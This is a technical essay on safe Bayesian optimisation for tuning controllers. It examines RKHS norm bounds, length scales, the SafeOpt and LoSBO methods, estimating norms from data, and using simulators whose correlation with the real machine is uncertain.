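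A slight change in a function can put it outside the space. With the kernel of the running example, which has length scale 1, the bump exp(−x²/(2s²)) has squared norm s²/√(2s² − 1) for s above 0.71. Its norm is 1 at s = 1 and 1.26 at s = 0.75. At s = 0.7 the bump has no finite norm, so it is outside the space, although a plot of it would look about as smooth as the others.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out that noise-free data can expose this failure. If the function lies outside the space, the smallest norm that fits the readings grows without limit as the readings become denser. For a bump with s = 0.5, the smallest norm is 1 with a single reading at the peak and 2.03 with readings at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. But the learner must run the machine at those settings to get these readings, and noise makes the fitted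 norm grow even when the function belongs to the space.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a short follow-up for control engineers, calls the assumption of RKHS membership harmless in most cases and criticizes the norm bound instead. I would extend the criticism to the length scale, since the narrow bump fails only because the kernel is too wide for it.

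### Length scales that are too long

Underestimating the length scale is safer than overestimating it. If we shorten the length scale of a squared exponential kernel with one parameter from ℓ to ℓ′, every function stays in the space and its norm grows by a factor of at most √(ℓ/ℓ′). An engineer who doubts the length scale can therefore halve it, multiply the norm bound B by 1.41 and keep the guarantee. This slows exploration. In the running example, the reach of the direct rule with random noise falls from 0.19 to 0.08.

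A learner that assumes too long a length scale has no similar protection. Suppose the true margin has norm at most 1.5 for a length scale of 0.25, but the learner assumes a length scale of 1. It measures 1 at x = 0, with an error of at most 0.1, and computes a lower bound of 0.23 at x = 0.5. If the true margin at 0 is exactly 1, the true margin at 0.5 could be as low as −0.97.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with Matérn kernels. When the assumed length scale was four times the true one, they report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, because the average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the 1 per cent that the guarantee allows. A length scale a fifth of the true one slowed exploration. The family of the kernel mattered less than the length scale in these tests. Using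 a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn space, with the same length scale, made essentially no difference to performance.

Many optimisers fit the length scale to the data as they go. Lübsen and Eichler describe a more careful Bayesian method, which infers a range of plausible length scales and widens the interval to cover them all. Either way, the data come only from the part of the safe region that the learner has visited. A margin that varies gently around the seed and drops steeply near a stability limit will appear to have a long length scale until the learner gets close to the drop.

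### Why readings cannot bound the norm from above

For B, even perfect readings would not be enough. Take the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), whose space contains functions with kinks. For functions on the whole line, its squared norm is

‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f′(x)²) dx.

Whatever upper limit on the norm someone calculates from finitely many readings, some function with the same readings exceeds it. A function can dip between two measured settings without changing any reading, and the norm grows as the dip narrows. A triangular dip that is 2 deep has a norm of 28 if it is 0.01 wide and 283 if it is 0.0001 wide.

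Readings can show that B is too small but not that it is large enough, because they give only a lower limit on the norm. The true function cannot have a smaller norm than the smoothest function that fits them. In the running example, readings of 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 0.5 require a norm of at least 2.13 without noise, or at least 1.73 if each reading may be off by 0.1, so B = 1.5 is too small. However, the machine has already run at x = 0.5 by then, and that trial would have been unsafe if the margin had been slightly lower.

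The norm bound B has to come from prior knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a value for B, except in trivial cases. Some formulas take a limit over ever larger sets of settings, and stopping at a finite set gives only a lower bound on the norm. Others express the norm in terms of frequencies, which helps intuition but doesn't give a value for B either.

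The kernel of the running example shows why frequencies are hard to use. In its squared norm, a component of frequency ω has a weight proportional to exp(ω²/2). At ω = 6, where one wave is about 1 unit long, this weight is 66 million times that of a very slow component. A ripple 0.0001 high at this frequency therefore contributes about as much to the norm as a slow component 0.8 high, yet it has no effect on safety and no engineer would notice it. This also makes it hard to choose a generous B, because it is unclear what a very conservative value would be, as Fiedler and colleagues remark.

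### Rules of thumb and guessed norms in simulation

Most implementations avoid specifying the norm bound B by fixing the width factor β. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work. They acknowledge that SafeOpt has succeeded in applications with such values, but a learner that must never make an unsafe trial has no tuning phase for finding a constant that works.

They first checked how often a band with β = 2 contains the whole function. They drew 100 random functions of norm 10 from the space of a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.14, and generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings for each function. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, which suggests that the band failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The readings came from settings between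 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so many failures may have occurred far from any data.

Their test of complete SafeOpt runs is more informative. They again used 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs for each, and set δ = 0.01 for methods that have a confidence level. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's value is above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

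| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee must hold for every function, so the column for the worst function is the one to compare with δ. With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, more than one run in eight was unsafe for one of the functions. The average rate of unsafe runs was below 1 per cent, so someone who tested the learner on a mixed collection of functions might conclude that it was safe.

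Setting B to the correct norm prevents all unsafe runs, but three runs in ten never start. Doubling B keeps more than two thirds from starting, so choosing a very large B for safety isn't practical either.

### Certifying settings with a slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It certifies settings from a Lipschitz constant L and a limit D on the size of the noise. If the learner has read y at setting z, it may try x when

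y − D − L · d(z, x) ≥ 0.

The true margin at z is at least y − D, and it can fall by at most L · d(z, x) between z and x, so the margin at x is at least zero. This is certain if L and D are correct. With several margins, the learner can apply the same test to each one, using its own L and D.

The Gaussian process now only chooses which permitted setting to try next. A wrong kernel or β may waste trials, but it cannot make a trial unsafe. The learner can even change β during a run. In the experiments, LoSBO used β = 2 and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, because it could safely use intervals that were too narrow.

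In the running example, the reading of 1 with D = 0.1 and L = 1.5 permits trials up to 0.60 from x = 0, further than β = 2 would. Near the edge of the safe region, the true margin can be just above zero, so a reading there may be negative although nothing is wrong. If such false alarms are costly, Fiedler and colleagues recommend subtracting 2D instead of D. Every certified setting outside the seed set then has a margin of at least D, so readings there cannot be negative. In the example, this reduces the maximum distance from 0.60 to 0.53.

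The noise limits may differ between settings, between trials, and between upward and downward errors. The rule also works with other limits on how fast the margin can fall, as long as they depend only on the distance.

LoSBO is not guaranteed to explore everything it could reach. The usual proof relies on using the same intervals to choose trials and to extend the safe set. In LoSBO, the Gaussian process's interval at a setting may become so narrow that the algorithm never tries that setting again, even though no single reading there was high enough to certify its neighbours. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but did not encounter any in their experiments.

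A variant of LoSBO needs no grid of candidate settings. The safe set is a union of balls around the measured settings, and the learner searches each ball separately for the most promising setting. In tests with one parameter, this variant did slightly worse than LoSBO but still better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. The experiments also included functions with two, six and ten parameters, and a fine grid would be impractical for the largest of these.

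### Whether a slope is any easier to know

Tokmak and colleagues object that engineers know neither the Lipschitz constant L nor the noise limit, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are logically right, because the narrow dip that makes it impossible to bound the norm from data also makes it impossible to bound the slope. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that the usual methods for estimating L do not suit safe exploration, because they need trials that must already be safe.

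Fiedler and colleagues reply that L, unlike B, has a meaning an engineer can work with. In their 2025 follow-up, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and they leave practitioners to judge case by case whether that is good enough. The original SafeOpt already needs both L and B. LoSBO's safety no longer depends on the kernel or B, but it requires a limit on the noise.

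Another advantage of slopes is that the rule needs L to be correct only where the margin is positive. If the margin is continuous, it reaches zero somewhere on the straight line from a safe setting to an unsafe one. As with an unsafe gap, the slope up to that point is enough to make the rule reject the unsafe setting, however steeply the margin falls afterwards. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a in each step. It settles down at a = 0.9999 and diverges at a = 1.0001, so performance changes abruptly near a = 1. A Lipschitz constant for the whole range would have to be huge, but an engineer choosing L can ignore what happens after the system has become unsafe. If the margin jumps at the limit, as it might when a gripper loses contact, no L is valid and LoSBO fails, as does any RKHS method with a continuous kernel.

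The experiments do not show how well engineers can choose L. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, which is impossible with a real machine because its true function is unknown. A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B. In the running example, if the true slope can reach 3 instead of 1.5, the margin at the edge of the permitted range could be −0.9.

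### Estimating the norm during the run

Tokmak and colleagues keep the RKHS intervals and estimate B from the data in every round. They generate m random functions that fit the readings up to noise, and compare their norms. Each function is a weighted sum of several hundred bumps. Some bumps are centred at the measured settings, with weights that make the function fit the readings. The others have random centres and random weights between −a and a.

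The learner sorts the m norms, discards the r largest as outliers and takes the largest remaining norm as B. A binomial formula limits r. With the values used in the experiments, m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the learner may discard nearly 80 norms, so B is roughly the 92nd percentile. A neural network also predicts the norm from the history of the run, and B is never set below this prediction. The network makes the choice of B more conservative and saves computing time, but the guarantee holds without it.

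The guarantee has two layers. With confidence at least 1 − κ over the draw of the random functions, all trials are safe with probability at least

(1 − γ)(1 − δ).

With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 89.1 per cent. The main assumption is that in every round, given the readings, the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a prior on the true function and essentially puts them in the Bayesian setting, but they argue that choosing B in advance also restricts the possible functions, and that their method can at least adjust to the data.

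How much it adjusts is easy to calculate without noise. Each random function is then the sum of two orthogonal parts. One is the smoothest function s through the readings, and the other is random and equals zero at every measured setting. For given random centres zⱼ, the expected squared norm is

‖s‖² + (a²/3) Σⱼ σ²(zⱼ),

with σ computed for λ = 0. The first term is the lower limit that any data provide. The second does not depend on the values of the readings. It depends on a, on the number of bumps and on how much of the range is still far from any measurement. Before the first reading, 500 bumps with a = 1 give an expected squared norm of 167, or a norm of about 13. So the engineer no longer chooses B but chooses a and the number of bumps instead, and these choices decide how much the estimate allows for what the learner has not seen. An unobserved dip does not change the estimate at all.

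The first numerical test confirms that the method works when its assumption roughly holds. Tokmak and colleagues drew 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for only two of them, well within the permitted 10 per cent, and the estimates became tighter as readings accumulated. But the true functions, like the random functions, were sums of randomly placed bumps, and their norms were smaller than those the random functions have before any data.

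Two formulas are worth checking before implementing the method. The printed algorithm keeps the larger of the new and previous estimates, but the proof keeps the smaller. Because the starting value is infinite, the printed version would never produce a finite B. The width factor is correct when the ridge parameter equals the noise constant R, but the regression formulas set it to R². With R = 0.01, this makes the noise term at least ten times too small.

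Keeping the smaller estimate also needs care, because the result is too low if any round's estimate is too low. Tokmak and colleagues extend the guarantee to all rounds with a supermartingale argument. I would be more cautious and divide γ and κ among the planned rounds in advance.

### Local norms, simulations and a real pendulum

A function that is steep only in the unsafe region still has a large norm, which makes the learner cautious everywhere. Tokmak and colleagues therefore also estimate norms on small cubes of several sizes around each measured setting, and keep the full range as an option. The learner finds a candidate trial in each cube and runs the one with the greatest uncertainty. Each cube has its own grid, so the method can handle more parameters than SafeOpt with a single grid. Because the theorem applies to each cube separately, a guarantee for the whole run would require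 dividing the failure probability among the cubes.

The benefit of local norms depends on the kernel. Local norms can be much smaller than the global norm for Matérn kernels, which Tokmak and colleagues used. For the squared exponential kernel, a function's values on any small interval determine it everywhere, so its norm on the interval equals its norm on the whole line.

In a one-dimensional test with a true norm of 5, their method found the optimum without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with B = 25 was too cautious to find it in the available trials, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe settings. To imitate the step from simulation to reality, Tokmak and colleagues then trained control policies for six simulated systems, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, and changed the systems afterward, for example by adding wind. Their method adjusted each policy by adding a constant correction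 to its outputs, which required tuning one to eight parameters. It improved the reward in all six systems without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt with a small B often violated the limit and crashed the lander, while a large B mostly led to overly cautious exploration or an early stop. With six and eight parameters, SafeOpt's grid was so coarse that it hardly explored even with a small B.

On a real Furuta pendulum, the learner tuned two gains of the balancing controller. It improved the controller considerably and stayed safe in all 30 trials. The comparisons show how a badly guessed B harms SafeOpt, but they do not include LoSBO or SafeOpt with a correct B.

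Fiedler's general objection to random-function models applies to this method too, because the machine is one fixed function. In May 2026, Wenzel and colleagues, including Fiedler and Tokmak, wrote that, to their knowledge, no reliable way to estimate the norm with a solid theoretical foundation existed before theirs. Taken literally, this would mean that the 2025 estimator is unreliable, lacks a solid theoretical foundation, or both.

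In their own method, they measure the function on ever finer sets of settings and track the squared norm of the smoothest function through the readings. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the space requires, the gap between this squared norm and the true function's shrinks like a power of the spacing h. They fit the curve c − c′hᵇ to the squared norms and take √c as the estimate of the true function's norm. In a second version, they extrapolate the increments and add them up to estimate an upper bound.

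The method needs noise-free readings at settings that are all safe to test, so it suits a computer model rather than an untested machine. It covers kernels of finite smoothness, such as Matérn kernels, but not the squared exponential kernel. It would still miss a narrow dip between the finest measured settings, because the extrapolation assumes that the spacings already tested show how the norm will continue to grow.

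### When the correlation between outputs is uncertain

With several outputs, the engineer also has to supply M. In the earlier two-output example, assuming a correlation of 0.9 can lead to certifying a setting where the machine's margin is −1. Lübsen and Eichler therefore treat the correlations as unknown. They distinguish a main task, such as the real machine, from supplementary tasks, such as simulations of it. They estimate a confidence set of correlation matrices from the data and enlarge β accordingly, in both the Bayesian and the frequentist setting.

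We can work out how large the correction must be with a quantity from *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*. Let M′ be the matrix in the regression and M another matrix in the confidence set, and let h be the largest eigenvalue of M′⁻¹M. For two outputs with correlations ρ′ and ρ, h is the larger of

(1 + ρ)/(1 + ρ′) and (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ′).

In the frequentist case, a function with norm B under M has a norm of at most √h · B under M′. The learner can keep M′ in the regression if it multiplies B by the largest √h over the set, and the noise term of β does not change. In the Bayesian case, if the settings were fixed in advance and λ is the noise variance, the true standard deviation of the error is at most √h times the calculated σ, so all of β is multiplied by √h. The probability that the set misses the right matrix is added to δ.

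In the noise-free example, the simulator returns a margin of 1. With ρ′ = 0.9 and B = 1.03, the machine's margin is 0.90 ± 0.45. If the correlation could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.95, the largest h is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the half-width doubles and the lower bound drops from 0.45 to almost zero. If the correlation could be as low as 0.5, the lower bound is −0.10 and the learner is not allowed to try the setting. Underestimating a correlation widens the interval by a much smaller factor. If the regression uses ρ′ = 0.6 and the true value is 0.95, √h is only 1.10, although the learner then also gets less information from the simulator.

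In the frequentist version, a fixed pair of functions has no true correlation that more data could reveal, because any invertible M gives them a finite norm. The guarantee requires B to be a valid norm bound for at least one matrix in the set. If the set comes from Bayesian inference, this assumption relies on the random-function model that the frequentist version was meant to avoid.

Lübsen and Eichler used the Bayesian intervals to compare learners with and without supplementary tasks on two benchmark functions and a controller tuning problem. They report that supplementary tasks significantly improved sample efficiency, so the extra width of the intervals did not cancel the gain from the additional data. They illustrate the source of this gain with an example in which a strongly correlated second task puts the optimum in the safe set from the start, while a learner with only the main task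 needs several trials to get there.

### When a simulator helps and when it endangers the machine

That illustration also describes the most dangerous situation, because the learner relies entirely on the simulator for its first step into an unexplored region. If the simulator is accurate there, the learner saves many trials.

Evidence about the correlation comes only from settings where both the simulator and the machine have run, and at first these are all near the seed. If the simulator leaves out something that matters only at high gains, such as a limit on motor torque, the two margins agree almost perfectly near a seed with low gains. The confidence set then shrinks around a high correlation, and more trials near the seed shrink it further. β hardly grows, so a good margin in the simulator can lead the method to certify an unsafe setting at high gains.

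A learner should therefore use a simulator to certify new settings only if the engineer knows enough about what the simulator leaves out to limit how far the simulated and real margins may differ there. Such a limit is easier to judge than a correlation. If the margins differ by at most 0.3 and the simulator has no noise, any simulated margin of 0.3 or more certifies the setting without using M or B.

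Without such a limit, the learner can still use the simulator as LoSBO uses its Gaussian process. It proposes trials using the joint model, then permits only those that pass the slope rule, which uses the machine's own readings. A wrong correlation then only slows the learner down. The simulator could also help to choose L, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest. Safety would then depend on the simulator again, but only on its steepest slope being right. If the simulator overestimates every margin by the same amount, its slopes are still correct, whereas a certificate based on its predicted margins could be wrong everywhere.
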